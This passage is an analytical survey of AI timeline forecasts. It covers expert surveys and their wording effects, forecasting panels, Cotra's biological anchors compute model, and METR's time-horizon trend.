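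Some of the statistician's choices affect the combined forecast much more than others. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski proposes four changes to the analysis and rates each for its effect and for his confidence that it is an improvement. Replacing the gamma distribution with more flexible curves barely changes the combined forecast. Taking the median of the individual curves instead of their mean changes it a lot, but he has very low confidence that the median is better. He is most confident about showing how widely the answers vary, which doesn't change the numbers.

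The 2047 figure does not show that variation. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, so its estimate of the average opinion is more precise and its published confidence band is narrower, but the researchers were no closer to agreement. They also seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed. When asked how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from those of the typical AI researcher, 44 percent said "not much" and only 10 percent said "a lot".

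### The effect of wording

The two ways of asking for the three numbers produced different dates, although they should give the same one. People who supplied years put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, and do not know which version of the question gives more accurate answers.

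Each version of the question may suggest an answer. Naming the year for a 90 percent chance starts from the idea that HLMI will very probably happen, while someone giving a probability for ten years from now can start from zero. The 17-year difference is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the combined date moved 13 years, from 2060 to 2047.

The shift between surveys still looks genuine. The team used both versions of the question in both years and gave them equal weight, so the wording cannot explain the change. Even the version that produced later dates had a figure of 34 years in 2023, below the combined figure of 37 years in 2022. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but people who had published at the original two gave very similar answers to the full sample. The surveys therefore support the claim that researchers' expectations moved sharply in fourteen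 months better than they support 2047 as the right year.

Surveying the same people again measures changes of mind more directly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, including some who had answered in 2016. This was apparently the first time anyone had resurveyed the same people about AI forecasts. The 2019 survey also used a different milestone, machines that can collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks. "Almost all" is easier to satisfy than the earlier milestone's "every", so dates for the two milestones do not belong in one series.

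Wording can have far larger effects on answers to questions about remote possibilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question gave examples of the odds of unlikely events. AI researchers may be somewhat less affected by wording because they have more practice with numbers.

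### Sixty-nine years between two similar questions

The survey team randomly assigned 774 respondents to the question about full automation of labor, which covers every occupation. Their combined date was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for HLMI, which covers every task. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. It is surprising because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one complex task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

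Some respondents may have given a date for adoption when the question asked only about feasibility. This mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

Also, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This difference probably explains a small part of the 69-year gap at most, since it could explain most of the gap only if respondents thought a catastrophe or a very long halt to research was likely.

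The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 mentions), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). They therefore have the jobs that are hardest to automate in mind when they give their date, while someone answering the HLMI question can read "every task" and think of typical tasks.

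Other answers in the same survey fit this explanation. Researchers expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19, and solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27, or by 2050. HLMI should not arrive before machines can do the hardest task it includes, but researchers expected it in 2047, three years earlier. This inconsistency is not conclusive, because different random groups answered the two questions and very few human workers can solve such problems. But it suggests that people who said 2047 had not gone through a list of everything machines would need to do.

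Respondents may also have pictured desk work when they read "tasks" and physical work when they read "occupations". In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that "every task" is a very high bar and covers more than intellectual tasks. A respondent who overlooked the non-intellectual tasks would have given a date for something more like AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, which excludes physical work.

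A summary that gives only 2047 leaves out half of the evidence. Grace acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that her headline date "biasedly" omitted the answers about full automation. Adamczewski recommends combining the two sets of answers into one forecast. He expects this to change people's understanding of the results a great deal, and is moderately confident that it is an improvement. Averaging the two curves would put the 50 percent date somewhere between their separate dates of 2047 and 2116.

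His proposal makes sense if both groups were predicting the same event and the wording only pushed their answers in different directions. If one group was predicting when the machines would be invented and the other when they would spread through the economy, the combined date would describe neither event. The surveys give no way to tell which of these happened, or how often.

### What researchers expect after HLMI

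AI Impacts has never asked its survey respondents for the year of a singularity. In the closest questions, it asked them to suppose that HLMI exists and say what would follow. Roughly 200 to 400 people answered each of these questions in each survey.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
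| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The argument in the first row is that once AI systems carry out nearly all research and development, every improvement in AI speeds up technological progress, including the improvement of AI itself. This loop could make progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents judged how likely this argument is to be broadly correct. The word "could" makes it easier to accept, because a respondent can agree that such an acceleration is possible without expecting it.

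Respondents were also more divided than the median suggests. In the 2016 survey, 29 percent called the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21 percent gave it about even odds, and 50 percent called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The published percentages put the median exactly on the border between "unlikely" and "about even". Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but took the possibility seriously.

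The other rows separate two of the meanings of "singularity". Faster technological progress is close to Kurzweil's sense, while AI that is vastly better than humans is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. Researchers thought faster progress was more likely than vastly better AI over both periods, which is a little surprising if such AI is supposed to cause the acceleration. Respondents may have thought that very large numbers of machines at roughly human level would be enough, or they may have read "dramatically" as a lower bar than "vastly".

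These answers can be put into the formula for moving from one date to the other if we treat the combined forecasts and medians as one person's beliefs and assume that the delay does not depend on when HLMI arrives. In the combined forecast, HLMI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047. If it arrives by then, at least thirty years will have passed by 2077, so the chance of dramatically faster progress by 2077 is at least 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent. This is a minimum because it leaves out cases in which HLMI arrives after 2047. For AI that is vastly better than humans, the minimum is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent.

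The same method puts the chance of dramatically faster progress by 2045, Kurzweil's date, below 40 percent. HLMI has less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by then, and the faster progress would have to follow in less than thirty years. The chance is probably far below 40 percent, since HLMI arriving in 2040 would leave only five years. Using the date for full automation instead of the one for HLMI would lower the chance much further. Kurzweil also predicts a transformation of human life, which is a stronger claim than a dramatic increase in the pace of progress.

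*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier survey that asked experts directly about the delay. Their median estimate was a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. The survey defined this as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is an easier milestone than doing every task better and more cheaply. The experts expected superintelligence less than thirty years later, possibly as late as the 2070s, so this survey also allows a long interval between the two events.

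The answers in the table stayed stable while the forecast date of HLMI moved a long way, and it is hard to say why. Researchers may see the two questions as separate, which would be reasonable, because faster progress toward HLMI is little evidence of what HLMI would do. But 10, 20 and 80 percent are also the kind of round numbers people give when they have no particular method. At most, the answers show that AI researchers as a group do not think human-level AI would normally lead to a rapid explosion.

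### A panel that predicts its own agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel, which includes superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. It asked about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Experts gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. Including the 20 percent chance that it does not moves their median to roughly 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median of 2047 if AGI arrives before 2100, so their overall median must be later than 2047.

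These dates are for when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may be before or after AGI arrives. A panelist who expects a qualifying system in 2035, followed by five years of argument over whether it qualifies, should answer 2040. If the panelist instead expects colleagues to mistake an impressive product that falls short of the definition for AGI, they should give a date earlier than the one they expect for AGI itself.

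This design lets the institute use its panel to settle questions that may never have an official test, such as whether a system beats 90 percent of professionals in every office occupation. But readers, and perhaps panelists, overlook that the forecasts are about whether the panel will agree. The same thing happened with an earlier question about scenarios for 2030. The average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to say that the world most closely resembles a scenario of rapid progress, but the institute's report presented this figure as the probability of that scenario. The two can be very different, since a panelist could be certain that rapid progress will not happen and still expect 23 percent of colleagues to say that it did. The institute corrected the report after criticism from a blogger who writes as titotal, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's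 *Introducing LEAP*.

Even the institute's own article gives two different standards for its AGI question. The full definition compares the system with a professional at the 90th percentile, but a footnote describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a profession is far harder to beat than one at the 90th percentile, so a reader who saw only the footnote would think the 2050 date referred to a much more capable machine.

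The panel also forecast how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same figures, with 8.5 percent for level 10.

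Level 10 comes close to a singularity in Kurzweil's sense, although it doesn't require change to become self-accelerating or impossible to predict. If it is read that way, the experts gave something like a singularity about a one in nine chance by 2040. They gave levels 9 and 10 together a 35 percent chance, compared with 20 percent for AGI by 2039 (the conditional forecast of 25 percent, multiplied by 0.8 to remove the condition). The comparison is rough because the impact figures are averages, which a few high answers can raise, while the AGI figures are medians. But it suggests that some experts expect AI to change the world as much as agriculture did, and to do so before it meets the institute's definition of AGI or before the panel agrees that it has.

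Among people who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the expected level for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Because the same people answered both times, changes in the panel's membership cannot explain the increase.

### Questions with a fixed test

Metaculus, by contrast, uses specific tests to decide when AGI has arrived. Its question about the first general AI system depends on the four tests described earlier, which include holding a two-hour conversation and assembling a model Ferrari, and doesn't require anyone to agree that the system is intelligent. A separate question about "weak" AGI uses easier tests, including a school mathematics exam and the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and doesn't require a robot.

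Fixed tests reduce arguments about definitions, but passing them is not the same as having the ability they are meant to represent. A company could own a machine with all the necessary skills and never ask it to assemble a toy car. The forecast would then depend on when someone arranged the demonstration. A system could also pass all four tests and still be unreliable at work that takes weeks. People who quote the result as "the date of AGI" usually mention neither possibility.

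Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that central estimates for AGI from prediction markets fell in the 2030s, a decade or more before most survey dates. Part of the difference must come from the markets' easier milestones. Part may come from the participants, who choose which questions to answer and are more likely to forecast AGI if the subject already interests them. The AI Impacts surveys at least try to reach everyone on a list of names, but an open platform has no such list, so nobody can calculate a response rate or compare participants with non-participants.

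The two groups disagree more sharply about what happens next. The Metaculus median puts superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median researcher gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, even though HLMI is much more advanced than weak AGI and the remaining step should be shorter. The two questions define the final stage differently, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and Metaculus users seem to expect much faster progress. Adding the Metaculus delay to an HLMI date from the surveys therefore combines forecasts from groups that disagree about how AI develops.

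### Does knowing AI help in predicting it?

AI researchers know how current systems work and which problems have proved hard to solve, but predicting when someone will solve them also requires judgments about investment, politics and chip supply. A career in machine learning gives little practice in making such forecasts and learning from the results. Grace and colleagues say that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, and that specialists in other subjects have often predicted poorly.

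Averaging can help because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. Hundreds of people who answered one version of a question differed systematically from hundreds who answered the other, which shows that the wording produced shared errors. Inviting ten times as many researchers would make both averages more precise but would not close the 17-year gap between them.

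Superforecasters have demonstrated skill mostly on questions that are settled within months or a few years. Nobody has demonstrated skill at forecasting the arrival of human-level AI, which would require having been right about similar events several times. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared shorter-term forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress and found that AI experts had done better than superforecasters, though both had underestimated it.

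Accuracy on short-term questions may not show whose long-term forecasts are more reliable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. The two groups agreed on what AI would soon be able to do but disagreed about how far those abilities were from human level.

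Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She argues that governments already rely on some view of the future whenever they decide whether to regulate a technology, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. This justifies using the surveys to reject claims that human-level AI is certainly near or certainly centuries away. It gives much less support to choosing 2047 over 2040 or 2057, the dates from the two groups of researchers who answered different versions of the question.

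## Dates based on the computing power needed

Kurzweil asked when a cheap computer would run as fast as a brain. Later forecasters have asked when a developer could afford to train a human-level system, which takes far more computing than running one. They first estimate how much training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such a system would need. They then project how much the best-funded developer could buy each year, given rising budgets, falling prices and better algorithms. The forecast date is the first year in which that developer could buy enough.

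The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially in scientific research. Transformative AI is an easier target than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because it may leave some tasks to people.

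### From brains to training compute

Cotra put the brain's speed at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a tenth of Kurzweil's figure. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second, so her figure is near the top of the range if each signal counts as one operation. She assumed that engineers' designs would be less efficient than the brain, and allowed a transformative model 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience at human speed. The training compute is then:

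operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per training example × number of examples

Larger neural networks need more training examples. A network this fast, built like those of 2020, would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Cotra was most uncertain about the length of each example. She called it the effective horizon length, meaning roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be months for learning to master unfamiliar skills, such as a new branch of mathematics. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and split the range into three. With a typical short horizon of 32 seconds and about 3 × 10¹³ examples, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³, or roughly 10³¹ operations.

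Cotra also made three estimates from other biological quantities. She called all six "anchors" and gave each a weight equal to her probability that it was about right.

| Anchor | Basis | Median operations needed | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, scaled up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples of about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
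| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples of about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She then lowered the probability of amounts that companies could easily have afforded by 2020, because nobody had produced transformative AI with them. This raised the median to 10²⁸ operations. For her estimate based on evolution, she assumed 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each computing about as much as a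 tiny worm (10⁴ operations per second), for 10¹⁶ seconds.

The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and the weights are Cotra's own judgments. She put 35 percent of the weight on anchors below the medium-horizon one and 35 percent on anchors above it, so that anchor largely determines the middle of her forecast.

### Finding the year

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. After that, spending would double every two to two and a half years, up to 1 percent of the largest national economy. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three and a half years. According to *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's summary of the report, the model's estimated probability that the necessary computing would be affordable was about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent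 by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

A simplified version of the calculation uses only the medium-horizon anchor. In 2025, $1 billion buys 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations at 3.8 × 10¹⁸ per dollar, a figure Cotra corrected in 2022. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, it has halved twice since 2020, so those operations are worth 1.5 × 10²⁸ with 2020 algorithms. The anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴, two million times more, or 21 doublings. Budgets, prices and algorithms each contribute one doubling every two and a half years, or 1.2 doublings a year in total. At that rate, the affordable amount reaches the requirement after about 17 years, in 2042.

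Raising the requirement by a factor of 1,000 adds ten doublings and moves the date to 2050, while lowering it by the same factor moves the date to 2034. The 2050 date is probably too early, because the developer would by then be spending $1.25 trillion on one training run. That spending would stay within Cotra's ceiling only if the largest national economy produced $125 trillion a year, several times what the United States produces now.

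The affordability assumptions can matter even more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters answered questions about similar quantities and expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years and the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their answers into Cotra's model, kept her anchors, and got a median date of about 2090. By 2023, developers had spent more on a training run than the superforecasters expected by the end of 2024.

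In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability for a date by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. She made part of the change because a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had thought, owing to newer chips, discounts for large buyers and more efficient use of the hardware. At 1.2 doublings a year, that difference equals less than three years of growth.

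The first reason she listed was that she now required less of the AI, so the dates 2050 and 2040 refer to somewhat different machines. She now thought that automating most of the work in AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up the development of AI that automates the other sciences. This change also made short horizons more plausible, since a model might write useful research code without being able to learn new skills as efficiently as people.

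### What six years of evidence changed

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra was close on budgets and prices but badly wrong about algorithms. It relies on John Crox's review of a successor model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6 times a year. (Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, used above, give only 2.3 times.) Data from Epoch AI showed growth of 10.7 times a year, because each year developers had 3.6 times as much computing power and used it three times as efficiently.

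Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to match a well-known 2012 program fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. She assumed progress toward transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains. At the frontier, the computing power needed has been halving about every seven or eight months. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other.

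The crossing date can be recalculated from a real training run. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, the same result would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms.

| Operations needed with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's rates (2.3 times a year) | Recent rates (10.7 times a year) |
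| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10³¹ | 2034 | 2027 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ | 2042 | 2030 |
| 3 × 10³⁷ | 2050 | 2033 |

At the recent rates, a thousandfold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by only three years. But these rates may not last. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely, because each new run takes a larger share of them. They can outgrow it for a while if companies concentrate their chips, and Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

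If training compute grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year from 2025, while algorithms kept getting three times more efficient each year, the middle date in the last column would move from 2030 to 2031. If algorithms had improved only at Cotra's rate since 2020 and continued to do so, the middle date would be about 2039. The slowdown in chips therefore affects the date much less than the rate at which algorithms improve, which is also harder to measure.

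Most of this evidence counts against Cotra's numbers rather than the method. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current expectations, but the match is weak confirmation because many people expect AGI around 2030 on the basis of the same trends. Nobody will know whether the estimate of the computing power needed was right until someone trains an AGI.

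One fault does lie in how Cotra built the model. As *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected, she used single estimates for prices, spending and algorithmic progress, so the final forecast left out her uncertainty about them. The model gave only an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, which is now the central estimate with corrected inputs. Using a range of rates for algorithmic progress would have made an early date look much less surprising.

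### Is the brain a useful guide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, rejected the whole approach. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the dispute, which began with an essay he subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He did not trust the anchors, and he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Similarly, an engineer in 1900 could not have built a working airplane by spending more on existing methods.

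Some of Cotra's own figures support his distrust. AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, took about 10²³ operations to train. Cotra estimates that animals' nervous systems performed more than that in every second of evolution. If evolution's computation were a good guide to training needs, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. The lifetime anchor, by contrast, has proved too low. Grok 4's training was worth about twelve times that anchor's median, and it did not produce transformative AI.

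Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report does not make. He also argued that the method is useful for "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. Training one enormous model with existing techniques is a brute-force approach. If it would work at some price, the year that price becomes affordable is roughly the latest date to expect human-level AI, and a cleverer approach could only bring the date forward. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky, who expected AI sooner than Cotra did, but it does not address doubts that brute force would work at any price.

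The choice of anchor has also mattered less than critics expected. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's estimates, since the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. This cancellation may be luck, because the anchors are far apart. The short-horizon and evolution anchors differ by ten orders of magnitude, which would take about 28 years to cover at Cotra's rates, and longer if spending hit a ceiling.

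Newer models no longer use the brain to estimate the computing power needed. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's training compute and its performance. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that bases its estimate on the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. Sarma and colleagues found that the central estimates of models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s.

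### Is computing power the bottleneck?

An affordable training run could still fail for lack of data or good training methods. One commenter on Cotra's update compared the 22 trillion data points her median model would need with an estimated 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text. The commenter suggested that audio, video and human feedback could supply some of the rest.

The main argument for focusing on computing power, according to Epoch AI's summary, is that researchers proposed many of today's successful techniques decades ago, but the techniques became competitive only when enough computing power was available. Astral Codex Ten adds that, as of 2026, scaling had continued to work without the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky expected. This is good evidence that more computing power produces better models, but not that it will produce every ability they still lack.

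Cotra accepted part of the objection. In a passage quoted in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), she expected her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, when data, testing or regulation might cause delays. She expected it to underestimate the chance in the long term, because researchers would probably have found another route. She used the model's output as a rough forecast only for dates between 10 and 50 years away.

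### A date for the machine, not its effects

The definition of transformative AI refers to the Industrial Revolution, and Cotra associated such AI with world economic growth of about 30 percent a year instead of 3. But the calculation does not model how an economy would respond to the AI. Epoch AI's summary suggests that Cotra would probably have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition.

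The superforecasters' answers imply very different probabilities for these events. Their figures for prices, spending and algorithms, combined with Cotra's anchors, imply about a 35 percent chance that enough computing power will be affordable by 2070. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked them directly, their median answers were 13 percent for AGI by that year and 3.75 percent for transformative AI, defined as world output at least 15 percent above any earlier year's. They may well have rejected Cotra's anchors, but they clearly did not expect AGI to bring such growth automatically.

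Cotra's revised threshold is closer to the idea of a singularity, because she expected AI that could automate AI research to set off an explosive feedback loop. That expectation influenced her choice of threshold, but her calculation does not test whether the loop would follow. It would give the same year whether the AI made AI research ten times faster or only 10 percent faster.

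## Dates based on measured AI abilities

Some forecasters measure what existing AI systems can do, rather than estimate the computing power a human-level system would need. They work out how fast the systems are improving and extend the trend to a level they regard as human. The most widely shared chart of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who post the chart often take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

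### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's unit is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. To measure it, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software. Some took a few seconds and others most of a working day. The researchers then gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed at nearly all of the shortest tasks and fail at most of the longest, so the results for each model fit a falling S-shaped curve:

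chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, and *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80 percent.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR's figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Those two points make *k* about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 26 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. It gives a 99 percent chance only for tasks that take a person about thirty seconds or less, though a two-parameter curve is unreliable that far from its midpoint.

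The human times are uncertain because METR averages people's successful attempts, leaves out the failed ones, and uses an estimate where nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. However, the trend could also be distorted if METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

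### A trend that has sped up

Bloom and colleagues found that the best models' 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly an hour by March 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (2025), estimated that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The 27 hours is how long the tasks take a skilled person, and a model may finish them much sooner.

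METR had to write new tasks because the best models were solving almost all of the old ones. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even an expanded set as nearly saturated. Measurements become very imprecise when a model solves almost every task. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at about 12 hours early in the year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, adds that the set contained few very long tasks and that the human times for those were often guesses. The November figure of 27 hours lies well inside that interval, so the difference between 12 and 27 is weak evidence of how much AI improved in between.

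METR's curve also treats each doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress before 2025 less impressive. It cannot explain the growth since then, because the best models had passed a 30-minute horizon by March 2025, and for tasks longer than 30 minutes Fithian's results are close to METR's assumption.

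### From 27 hours to a working year

Working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks adds up to 2,000 hours a year, which is 74 times as long as 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings. The table shows how long the trend would take from November 2026 to reach this and some other targets. Its third row assumes the 50 percent horizon stays 5.5 times as long as the 80 percent horizon, as it was for GPT-5.

| Target, in human working time | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
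| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month, 50 percent success | 2.6 | 9 months (2027) | 18 months (2028) |
| One year, 50 percent success | 6.2 | 22 months (2028) | 43 months (2030) |
| One year, 80 percent success | 8.7 | 31 months (2029) | 61 months (2031) |
| A 40-year career, 50 percent success | 11.5 | 42 months (2030) | 81 months (2033) |

Errors in the human task times have little effect on these dates. If all of METR's horizons were 2.3 times too long, the dates in the third column would move by about four months, whereas switching between the two doubling times moves the one-year date by 21 months.

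Treating the one-year date as a forecast of human-level AI assumes that the trend will continue, that the tasks represent real work, and that a 50% success rate is good enough.

Six more doublings are plausible given the trend of the last few years, but the recent pace may be partly due to a temporary boost. Companies have rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and is rewarded for its successes. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, companies will have little room to increase its share. The forecast will also get harder to check, because timing a skilled person on a one-year task means paying for a year of work.

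Whether a 50 percent success rate is enough depends on the job. If a person can quickly recognize a correct result, they can run four independent attempts and have a 94 percent chance of getting at least one that works. That doesn't help when mistakes are serious or hard to notice, and few year-long projects have a known correct answer to check against.

The assumption about real work is the most doubtful. The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers jobs such as nursing and plumbing, and METR's tasks include no work of that kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's narrower definition of AGI still covers every office occupation. A model that could finish a one-year software project might not meet either definition.

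### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's capabilities index draws on a wider range of evidence by combining many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A plain average of the scores would be misleading, because few models have been tested on every benchmark and each benchmark is informative for only a few years. At first all models fail it, and later they all get nearly full marks.

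The index uses a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for its capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty, *D*, and another, *a*, for how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. A computer searches for the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. The method can compare two models that have no test in common through other models that share tests with both, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

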